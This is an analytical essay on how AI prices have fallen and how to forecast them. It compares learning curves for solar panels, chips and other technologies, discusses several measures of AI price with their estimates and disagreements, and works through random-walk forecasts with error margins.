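Chips fit the typology awkwardly, but they seem to belong with solar panels. A modern processor contains billions of interdependent transistors, which should put it in the slow group. But according to IIT Delhi, complexity slows learning because engineers can hardly simulate or test a highly complex technology in a laboratory. Chip designers simulate their circuits extensively before manufacture, so they can find many mistakes without building anything. The factory then makes huge numbers of identical chips in a process with hundreds of steps, much as a solar factory does.

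Even the first copy of a trained model costs almost nothing to make, so experience with copying can't reduce the cost much further. Running a copy does cost money, but how much depends on chips, electricity and software.

Using the model in a hospital or a bank can also require a lot of local adaptation. Rooftop solar has a similar problem. *The structure of technological learning* notes that the non-equipment costs of a home solar system, such as permits and sales, remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Installation work could likewise be expensive for businesses even if the models are cheap.

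Software methods, such as better ways to train a model, are hard to fit to Wright's law because they have no obvious unit of production to count. Magee's patent estimates suggest they may improve quickly. Developers anywhere can use a new method once somebody publishes it, so knowledge can spread further than it does among construction crews. Companies that keep their methods secret slow this spread.

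The electrolyser study shows how much that could matter. It compares two kinds of machine for making hydrogen, one with a long industrial history and one with little. If costs fall with the combined production of both kinds, the newer kind starts with a large total that takes a long time to double, and it stays more expensive than the Western version of the older kind. If each kind's costs fall only with its own production, the newer kind doubles its small total quickly and eventually becomes cheaper. AI forecasters similarly have to decide whether rival companies share one history of improvement or have separate ones.

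A frontier training run looks more like a large engineering project. Only a few companies attempt one, each run differs from the last, and a change to one part of the training setup can cause problems in others. Learning should still be faster than it is for reactors, because developers can test ideas on small models first and don't have to wait a decade before the next run. The total cost of a run is a poor measure of learning, however, because developers choose to make their runs bigger. A run can therefore cost more than the previous one even when each calculation costs less.

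Gigawatt data centres are the part of AI that most resembles conventional energy projects. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and supplying that much power requires grid connections or new generating plants. The racks of computers inside can be nearly identical, but the land, permits and power supply differ from site to site. Much of the equipment around the chips, including transformers and cooling systems, is as mature as the compressors in Sievert's example.

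Geothermal developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants cost more in places such as New Zealand and Indonesia. AI companies may likewise find later data centre sites more expensive if they start with those that have spare power. Experience gained in one country can also fail to lower costs elsewhere. The estimated geothermal learning rate was 18% in the United States, though with only about 70% confidence that it is above zero, and negative worldwide. However, data centre builders could standardise, as wind turbine manufacturers did when they moved from many local designs to common platforms.

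### Why the parts don't add up to one learning rate

Suppose that chips make up half the cost of a computing project and get 20% cheaper each year, while the other half of the cost doesn't change. In the first year the total falls by 10%. After a decade the project will cost 55% of its original price, rather than the 35% someone would predict by extending that first-year rate, because chips make up less of the bill each year and their falling price saves less. By the tenth year the total is falling by only about 2% a year, even though chips are still getting 20% cheaper each year.

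Farmer and Lafond note that the rest of a solar system had not fallen in price as fast as the panels. The rest of the system matters even more for electrolysers, because supporting equipment and construction account for most of the investment cost. *The structure of technological learning* considers cases in which manufacturers worldwide share what they learn about making the core machine, and cases in which Western and Chinese manufacturers learn separately. It also finds good arguments for treating experience with the supporting equipment and construction as either global or local.

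An AI forecaster therefore needs to know each part's share of the total cost as well as how fast that part's cost is changing. Training a new model, answering a question with an old one and installing a model in a business use different mixtures of chips, power and skilled labour, so a learning rate that fits one may not fit the others.

### The record of computing

A simpler argument, which doesn't need this classification, is that AI runs on computers and computing has kept to its trend for decades. This is a better argument than any comparison with solar panels, because chips are a component of AI.

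In the series that Farmer and Lafond used, transistors got about 39% cheaper each year, memory chips 36% and hard disks 44%, compared with about 10% for solar panels. The transistor and memory series each cover nearly four decades. The longest series in the collection is for American milk, which got 2% cheaper a year for 79 years.

Computing costs have fallen exceptionally fast, but other technologies have also become cheaper by a steady percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's remark that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and reply that beer and offshore gas pipelines have followed the same kind of curve, only more slowly. Gates still has a point about speed, because Japanese beer got only about 3% cheaper a year, and a forecaster who expected it to improve as fast as the transistor would have been badly wrong.

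Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology's cost fell on average, the more its rate of decline varied from year to year. If yearly changes in memory chip prices follow a normal distribution, as the paper's model assumes, prices would rise in about one year out of eight even while the long-run trend held, so a single year of rising prices would be weak evidence that the trend had ended.

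Both papers cite research that found computing's improvement sped up over many decades, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Computing's history is a good reason to expect cheaper calculations, though the pace could be faster or slower than expected. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of power connections or of adapting a model to a particular business, which have their own cost histories.

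## What counts as the price of AI

The price of solar power can mean the cost of panels per watt, of a finished installation per kilowatt, or of electricity per kilowatt-hour. Panels got cheaper faster than the rest of the installation, but all three prices fell a long way during the 2010s. Someone who mixed them up would still have seen that solar was getting cheaper, but would have misjudged how fast.

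AI has at least six prices, and they have moved in different directions. Calculations and tokens have become cheaper, and the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen extremely quickly. Running the best available model has become more expensive, and AI companies' total spending on computation has risen sharply. Public data don't yet show whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling.

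Researchers usually state these trends as multiples, so a price that falls "five times a year" is a fifth of what it was twelve months earlier.

### Price per FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The price per FLOP is the cost of buying or renting chips divided by the number of operations they perform, and is AI's nearest equivalent to dollars per watt. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) takes its hardware trend from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, and gives it as a 30% fall in cost each year. But the Epoch page it cites is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which works out at a 23% fall in cost. Both rates are well above the 10% a year for solar panels in Farmer and Lafond's data, and below the 39% for transistors.

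The price of a whole machine can rise even as the price of computation falls. In August 2026, The Signal (2026), a newsletter relaying a report by The Information, said that prices for Nvidia's newest server systems would rise by roughly 17%. A machine that costs 17% more but does twice the work still costs less per unit of work.

FLOPs also leave out some of what makes a chip useful for inference, such as how quickly it fetches data from memory and exchanges data with other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These are totals rather than prices, but they imply that each unit of computing capacity supported about three-quarters more agent work than a year earlier, an improvement that price per FLOP would miss.

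### List price per token

AI companies publish separate prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces the input price from $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for its budget model GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, roughly halving every year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) starts from the same $60 but ends with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. On that calculation, the price fell by a factor of almost four each year. Neither calculation is wrong, but the estimated rate of decline depends heavily on which cheap model is used as the endpoint.

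Du tries to avoid this problem by sorting models into three tiers by input price: economy (under $0.50 per million tokens), mid-range ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (over $5). Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-range prices every 1.55 years. Flagship prices had no clear trend, since time explained only 3% of their variation. Time also explained little of the variation in the other two tiers (19% and 31%).

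Sorting models by price is an odd way to study falling prices, because a flagship model that drops below $5 leaves the tier, and the tier's prices then don't reflect the drop. Du also applies the boundaries inconsistently. The example of a mid-range trajectory begins with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023, which is far inside the flagship range, and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025.

Still, recent flagship prices appear to follow no trend. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in May 2024, cost $5 per million input tokens, and so did GPT-5.5 two years later. *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning that reports what each model cost to run, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

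Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) assembled 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given model fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Customers mostly save money by switching to a newer or smaller model.

The price businesses pay per token falls when they switch to cheaper models. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, found that American businesses paid $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, so part of the saving came from using cheaper and probably less capable models.

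### Price at fixed performance

Researchers hold quality constant so that they don't mistake a worse model for a drop in the price of AI. They usually choose a benchmark score and find the lowest price at which any model reaches it.

Gundlach and colleagues first posted their study of this price in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and used the cheapest provider's price for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software.

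They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

Price is the cost of running the test, t is time in years, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 would mean that the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year, because e^1.67 is about 5.3.

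The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence for software is very thin. A value below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the SWE-bench interval is consistent with no progress. Including the models that were neither better nor cheaper than their predecessors lowers the three estimates to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

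They also tried to estimate how much of the fall came from better software. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. Those prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. Removing the fall in hardware prices left a factor of a little over 3 a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance. Because this estimate is a remainder, it includes any error in the hardware trend or the assumption about competition.

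Prices fall at different rates even within one test. Among models grouped by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and only 1.7 a year in the lowest. One possible reason is that a high score is expensive when only one or two models can reach it, so its price can fall a long way as others catch up, whereas low scores were already cheap.

### Why the estimates disagree

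Other researchers have measured much faster and much slower declines. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis tracked the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. The median price fell by a factor of 50 a year, and the results ranged from nine to 900 depending on the score used to define equal performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a newer Epoch report on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The report estimates that this cost fell by a factor of 13 a year.

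Zhu's estimate is far lower. It comes from a hedonic index, which statisticians use for products whose quality keeps changing, such as computers. Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one measure of ability, estimated how price rises with ability, and calculated how the list price per token would have changed for a model of constant ability. That price fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms from January 2025 to July 2026, which is 40% a year (e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60), or a factor of 1.7.

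| Study | Period | What it priced | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | April 2023 to March 2025 | a token from a model with a given score | 50 times (median) |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | the cheapest answers that reach a given score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | a whole test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | a token at constant ability, across all models | 1.7 times |

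Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's median. They priced whole tests, and recent models write many more tokens per answer, which offsets part of the fall in price per token. They started a year later, so they missed a period when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had nearly ten times as many models per test. The spread between their score bands suggests a further reason, that any median depends on which scores the researchers include.

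The gap between Zhu and the newer Epoch report is harder to explain. Zhu's index describes the whole market, while Epoch follows the cheapest model, but this difference explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of ability. That price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and by a factor of 2.3 for those above the cutoff for the top quarter.

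Much of the rest probably comes from the number of tokens. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats Epoch's leading example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question, and in mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 67 tokens, or about 50 words. Luna must therefore have answered with hardly any written reasoning, and an index of token prices doesn't measure the saving from using fewer tokens.

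Counting tokens slows the measured price decline in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison, because their sample includes new models that write at length to reach new scores. It speeds up the decline in Epoch's comparison, because Epoch searched across models, settings and token limits for the cheapest way to reach a score, and a strong new model can often match an old score with a short answer.

The price in the Luna example fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is also much faster than Epoch's average of 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye say the 13-fold rate covers the past five years, but according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part. Roodman and Bye also write that AI is getting cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did. They seem to be comparing logarithmic rates,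 because a price falling at an eighteenth of AI's logarithmic rate would drop 13% a year, close to the 12% that Way and colleagues reported for batteries.

The average also doesn't show that the decline slowed. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news article on the report, gives the fall in price across the five tests as 66% a quarter at the start and 32% a quarter two years later. Compounded over a year, prices would fall by a factor of about 75 at the first rate and 4.7 at the second. On some tests the price didn't change for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

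Zhu's index also moves in jumps. Half of its total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when Zhu's data first included prices for cheap, capable and recently released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Anyone projecting these series has to decide whether that is a pause or a new trend.

The benchmarks add more uncertainty. Zhu found signs that models may have seen the questions from six important benchmarks during training. Excluding those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models but changed the measured distances between them, which the index depends on. In the version of the index that takes the ability scores at face value, excluding them reduced the estimated yearly price decline from 59% to 32%. Two of the six versions of the index that Zhu calculated are consistent with flat prices.

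### Price per completed task

A customer with work to do cares about the full price of getting it done, including failed attempts. If the model fails some of the time, and the customer notices each failure and tries again with the same chance of success, the average price is:

price per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / success rate

Suppose the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, while the number of tokens a model uses on a task rises from 20,000 to 500,000. The price of an attempt then rises from $0.20 to $0.50. But if the old model succeeded one time in four and the new one succeeds nine times in ten, the price per completed task falls from $0.80 to about $0.56. A forecaster who knows only the token price can't tell whether attempts or completed tasks have become cheaper.

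Token use has risen mainly because of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Customers usually pay for this reasoning at the rate for output tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that this reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens in runs with reasoning on. Higher effort settings raised that share and often added little accuracy.

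*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analogue circuits, shows the difference between this measure and price at fixed performance. The cost of reaching a given overall score has dropped sharply. But on questions that both older and recent models could answer fully, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from $0.052 before 2026 to $0.039 since July 2026. That saving came from cheaper models becoming able to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a fully correct answer rose, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper.

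The abstract of the August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* made a stronger claim, that "the buyer's price stopped falling" when counted per completed task. Zhu withdrew this in the November version because the data could not establish it. Whether the price rises or falls depends on the method and the months covered. The series starting in April 2025 rises 36% a year, the one starting in September 2025 more than doubles, and the one starting in March 2026 falls 38%. All three end in July 2026, and all have margins of error wide enough to include both rises and falls.

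The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their performance in Epoch's data, so they don't contradict Epoch's 13-fold rate. There will be no trustworthy general trend for this price until somebody records token use monthly.

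Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* (2026) reports that both companies now want customers to judge models by cost per task instead of cost per token. They argue that an expensive model may succeed at the first attempt. The argument is fair, but it also benefits companies that sell expensive models. The Signal relays OpenAI's claim of an 82% lower cost per completed task. This is the company's own figure for one benchmark of command-line work.

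Total spending doesn't show how the price of a task has changed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Customers may have been paying more for each task, or they may have been buying more tasks.

### The best model, and the cost of training it

The price of running the best model is what it costs to run a given test on whichever model holds the record at the time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this price has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test, while a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. In their example of how both can be true, computation for inference becomes ten times cheaper but beating the old record takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

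The rise is measured from very few models, since only seven set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. It also can't continue at the top of that range for long. If the cost rose 18-fold each year, a test that cost $100 to run would cost more than $580,000 three years later, and developers would presumably stop well before that.

Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more to run the models. With the cost of the test held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software, where record scores rose 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones. Epoch AI, in an article on whether these running costs will persist, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that training helps models make good use of longer outputs.

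In more recent results on Razavi-Bench, models could score about 88% for under $3 across the test's 150 answers and about 95% for about $8, but the final 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, cost the same per token as Gemini 4 Argon but generated about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. Some recent Claude models cost more than twice as much as Carbon but scored no higher.

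Training cost is what a developer spends to produce a model. Du lists $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, and attributes the 63-fold difference to a design that let DeepSeek train its model with about 115 times fewer FLOPs. By those figures, DeepSeek paid nearly twice as much per FLOP. The two models are not equally capable, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cost of training an equally capable model has fallen.

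Companies' total spending on computation gives a rough idea of how fast training costs are growing. Epoch AI's publications page reports that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training, so the cost of a single training run may have grown more slowly or more quickly.

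Customers pay some of the cost of training through token prices. Among 18 models in Du's data, a 10% higher training cost was associated with a token price about 4% higher, although the sample is small enough that the link could be due to chance.

### Which price answers which question

For adoption, the most useful measure is usually price at fixed performance. A business that wants to sort its email or summarise contracts needs a certain level of ability, and once some model reaches that level, what matters is when it becomes cheap enough. On Razavi-Bench, models can now answer nearly two-thirds of the questions reliably for about a cent each, so price is no longer much of an obstacle for those. The business should use a score band close to its own needs, because a price decline of 31 times a year leads to very different plans from one of 1.7 times a year. It must also add the cost of fitting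 the model into its work, which none of the six prices covers.

Whether AI can compete with human labour depends on the price per completed task. At a wage of $40 an hour, the $0.50 attempt in the earlier example costs as much as 45 seconds of a person's time. If somebody then spends three minutes checking the result, that costs $2, four times as much as the AI.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI and human work on tasks at the limit of each model's ability, which the model completed about half the time. The models cost roughly 3% as much as people, and that ratio did not rise as tasks became longer. It stayed well below 100% for tasks that models completed 80% of the time, and counting failed attempts didn't change this. The best models are becoming more expensive to run, but on this evidence they are still far cheaper than the people who could do the same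 work. For such tasks, whether the model succeeds matters more to an employer than a further fall in token prices.

Access to the best systems depends on the price of running the best model. A student or a small laboratory may find that last year's best performance has become almost free while this year's is harder to afford than last year's was. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if running costs keep rising, the strongest models may be available mainly to well-funded users. Who can build such a model depends instead on the cost of training.

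## Extrapolating AI prices with error margins

Whichever price a forecaster chooses, extending its past rate of change gives a single figure for 2030. That figure looks equally exact whether it is based on three years of data or thirty. Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide the error margin around such a forecast should be and how much a short price history widens it.

### The random-walk method

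The method uses the natural logarithm of the price, which turns a steady percentage fall into a steady subtraction. Each year the log price changes by an average amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log price in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, so a drift of −0.10 means the price falls by about 10% a year. The shock n(t) follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. This model is called a random walk with drift.

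The more familiar approach is to fit a straight line through the log prices. It treats an unusually high price as a temporary departure, so the forecast soon returns to the line. A random walk forecast starts from the latest price and doesn't return to the earlier line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

A forecast takes five steps:

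1. Collect m + 1 yearly prices, which give m yearly changes in the log price.
2. Estimate the drift as the average change. This equals the last log price minus the first, divided by m, because the prices in between cancel out.
3. Estimate K² by adding up the squared differences between each change and the drift, then dividing by m − 1.
4. For a forecast τ years ahead, add τ times the drift to the latest log price.
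5. Calculate the variance of the forecast error as K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the brackets, τ, comes from future shocks, which add K² to the variance each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, so its contribution to the forecast variance grows with τ². A very long history makes the second term almost disappear but doesn't reduce the first.

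The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes, so the normal distribution gives ranges that are too narrow. Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom corrects for this. The 95% interval is the central forecast plus or minus t × K × √(τ + τ²/m), where t is about 2 for a long series and much larger for a very short one.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that part of one year's shock carries over into the next. To allow for it, they replaced the bracket τ + τ²/m with:

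[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

The parameter θ sets how much of a shock carries over. It was set to 0.63 because that value reproduced the observed errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, too low to explain those errors, so 0.63 probably also makes up for other things the model leaves out.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in solar panel costs, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. The central forecast for 2030 is 15 cents, with a 95% interval from 2 cents to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction for autocorrelation, it would have been about 1%.

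The same calculation gives 45 cents for 2019, with an interval from 16 cents to $1.27. The actual price was 38 cents, so the forecast was again a little too high. Solar panels did better than their trend, but across all the technologies, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than the method predicted, so the solar result is no reason to lower every forecast.

### Three yearly changes against thirty

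Most AI price series cover only a few years. The table compares five-year forecasts for two technologies with the same volatility as solar panels, one with 30 yearly changes on record and one with three. The comparison leaves out autocorrelation.

| | 30 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/m | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| Multiplier from Student's t | 2.05 | 4.30 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval, in logs | 0.74 | 2.36 |
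| Largest likely error, as a factor | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The interval for the short series is about three times as wide on a log scale. If the central forecast is $1, the range is 48 cents to $2.10 for the long series and 9 cents to $10.60 for the short one. Uncertainty about the volatility accounts for more of the difference than uncertainty about the drift. Three price changes can be similar by luck, which would make an erratic price seem steady. With only three changes, the average squared error is infinite in theory, and Farmer and Lafond did not test the method on fewer than four.

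A forecaster could instead estimate the volatility, K, from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the log price. A price that falls by 40% a year, or 0.51 in logs, would then have a volatility of about 0.41, nearly three times that of solar panels. For a price that falls by 80% a year, the formula gives 1.24, but the fastest decline in the data was only 57% a year, for DNA sequencing.

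Monthly data improve the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of drift, which depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them. Eighteen monthly changes therefore give no better estimate of drift than two prices taken a year and a half apart.

### A worked example

Zhu's index of the price per token at constant ability is one of the few AI series with regular observations. Its natural log fell by 0.81 from January to December 2025 and rose by 0.05 from then to July 2026. The net fall of 0.76 over 18 months is a drift of −0.042 a month. If that drift continues, the price in July 2030 will be 13% of the price in July 2026.

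The volatility, K, is harder to estimate because Zhu reports only the three largest monthly changes, which were falls of 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10. But these and the totals for each period set limits on it. K would be about 0.063 a month if the other changes within each period were all equal, and about 0.105 if they were as uneven as possible without exceeding 0.10.

The forecast horizon is 48 months, so the bracket is 48 + 48²/18 = 176, and the multiplier for 18 changes is 2.11. The 95% interval for July 2030 is then:

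| Monthly volatility | Low end | Central forecast | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (lowest possible) | 2% of the July 2026 price | 13% | 77% |
| 0.105 (highest possible) | 0.7% | 13% | 250% |

This calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that the drift is constant, that monthly shocks are normal and independent, and that the index contains no error. The index moves in jumps, which a normal distribution describes poorly. If its shocks also carried over from month to month as strongly as the yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's data, even the lower volatility would give a high end of about 144%. Nobody has estimated θ for monthly AI prices, so that figure only shows how sensitive the result is to this carryover.

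Error in the price index matters at least as much. The log of the index falls by 0.34 a year in the slowest of Zhu's six versions and by 0.89 in the fastest. After four years, the price would be 26% of its starting level at the slowest rate and 3% at the fastest. The formula's error margin does not include these differences between versions.

The first seven months of 2026 provide a small test. Extrapolating from only the 11 changes in 2025 gives a central forecast of a further 40% fall by July 2026, but the index rose by about 5%. That outcome is just outside the 95% interval, which runs from a fall of 63% to a fall of 4%, if we assume the lowest volatility consistent with the data, but inside the wider interval implied by the highest.

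Zhu notes that an OECD index of AI prices fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. Joining that index to the 18-month series would give 40 months of data and, at the same volatility, make the four-year forecast interval roughly a quarter narrower. But the OECD index covers more kinds of AI and adjusts for quality differently, so joining them could create a false trend.

Forecasts from a single company's price list are weaker still. Du tracks OpenAI's input prices from $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 in November, $5 in May 2024 and $2 in April 2025. There are only three changes over those 25 months. Adjusting the formula for the unequal gaps between dates gives a drift of −1.30 a year and a volatility of 0.29. The central forecast for April 2030 is 0.3 cents per million tokens, with a 95% interval from less than 0.002 cents to 51 cents.

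Even that enormous range depends on which model continues the series. For May 2026, the same method gives a central price of 49 cents and an upper limit of $2.41. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 at that time, well above the interval, while its budget model GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1, fell within it. No statistical formula can determine whether the series should follow a company's main model, its cheapest one, or the cheapest way to match GPT-4, so the forecaster has to decide beforehand.

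### Why Wright's law is hard to apply

AI's output has grown so fast that it may have doubled many times within a short price history. Wright's law ties cost to doublings of cumulative production, so it might get more out of the data. Applying it to AI requires choosing a measure of production, such as tokens generated, chips made or FLOPs performed. Investment is another option, which for AI could mean spending on data centres. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow experience curves, notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow used investment in his original 1962 paper on learning.

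The same prices give a different learning rate for each measure of cumulative production. According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year and its capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold. If cumulative FLOPs and cumulative agent work have grown at these rates, Zhu's price decline of 40% a year implies a learning rate of 31% per doubling of FLOPs but 21% per doubling of agent work. If the cumulative number of chips doubled each year, an illustrative figure, the learning rate would be 40% per doubling of chips.

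The price history can't show which is right, because all three curves reproduce the same yearly fall. Sahal gave the reason in 1979. If the log of cumulative production grows by r each year and log cost changes by μ, the exponent in Wright's law is:

w = −μ / r

When cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a steady fall in price over time is equivalent to a steady fall with production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that this relationship held well across 51 products and technologies. In their longer solar series, the log price fell by 0.121 a year while log cumulative production grew by 0.318. Dividing the first number by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, which matches their direct estimate and implies a learning rate of 23%.

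Ups and downs in production could in principle distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law, but cumulative production smooths them out because it rises even in bad years. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, the standard deviation of growth was 0.20 for yearly production and 0.13 for cumulative production. AI output has grown rapidly throughout its short price history, so there has been no long slowdown in which to test whether prices follow production.

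The choice matters once growth rates change. Suppose limits on data-centre approvals slow the growth of cumulative FLOPs to 1.5-fold a year, while better software keeps cumulative agent work growing 4.6-fold a year. The FLOP curve then predicts that prices will fall by only 19% a year, while the agent-work curve and Moore's law still predict 40%.

Wright's law also requires an estimate of production before the data begin. Lafond and colleagues calculate it by dividing the first recorded year's output by its yearly growth rate. For milk, whose output grows slowly, this adds an enormous amount of earlier production. For agent work growing 4.6-fold a year, it adds only 28% of the first year's output, so the estimate hardly matters. It matters more for chips, because the forecaster must decide whether to include decades of graphics chips made for video games.

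A good fit wouldn't prove that using more AI makes it cheaper. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes the economist William Nordhaus's argument that production lowers costs, but lower costs also increase demand and therefore production. This seems likely for AI, since customers can quickly send more requests when tokens get cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, counted in patents, did not grow exponentially. They consider Moore's law simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate for business-as-usual forecasts. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if production sped up or slowed down, provided that production does affect cost.

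### Price and cost

Wright's and Moore's laws usually describe costs, but most AI data are prices. Much of the data on older technologies are also prices, and the difference is small when profit margins are stable. Lafond and colleagues warn that prices become misleading when sellers set them strategically, for example by selling below cost to drive out competitors.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts on token prices, says that the price of GPT-4-level output fell more than 40-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. It attributes this partly to better designs and chips, and partly to companies with spare capacity selling below the cost of serving another request. If so, prices could rise when the spare capacity runs out, even if the technology keeps improving.

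In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But this assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit. The price gap could also come from a subsidy at DeepSeek, or from both a subsidy and a large margin at OpenAI.

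Because open-weight models should sell for close to what they cost to run, Gundlach and colleagues also use them to separate costs from margins. Dividing their estimates for all models by those for open-weight models, and taking out the fall in hardware prices, splits the yearly decline in the price of a fixed test score as follows:

| Source of the decline | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
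| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Remainder, including margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The remainder is only a rough measure of shrinking margins, because open and closed models also differ in other ways. It is small for science questions and large for mathematics, so competition may explain anything from a small part of the decline to more than a third of it on a log scale.

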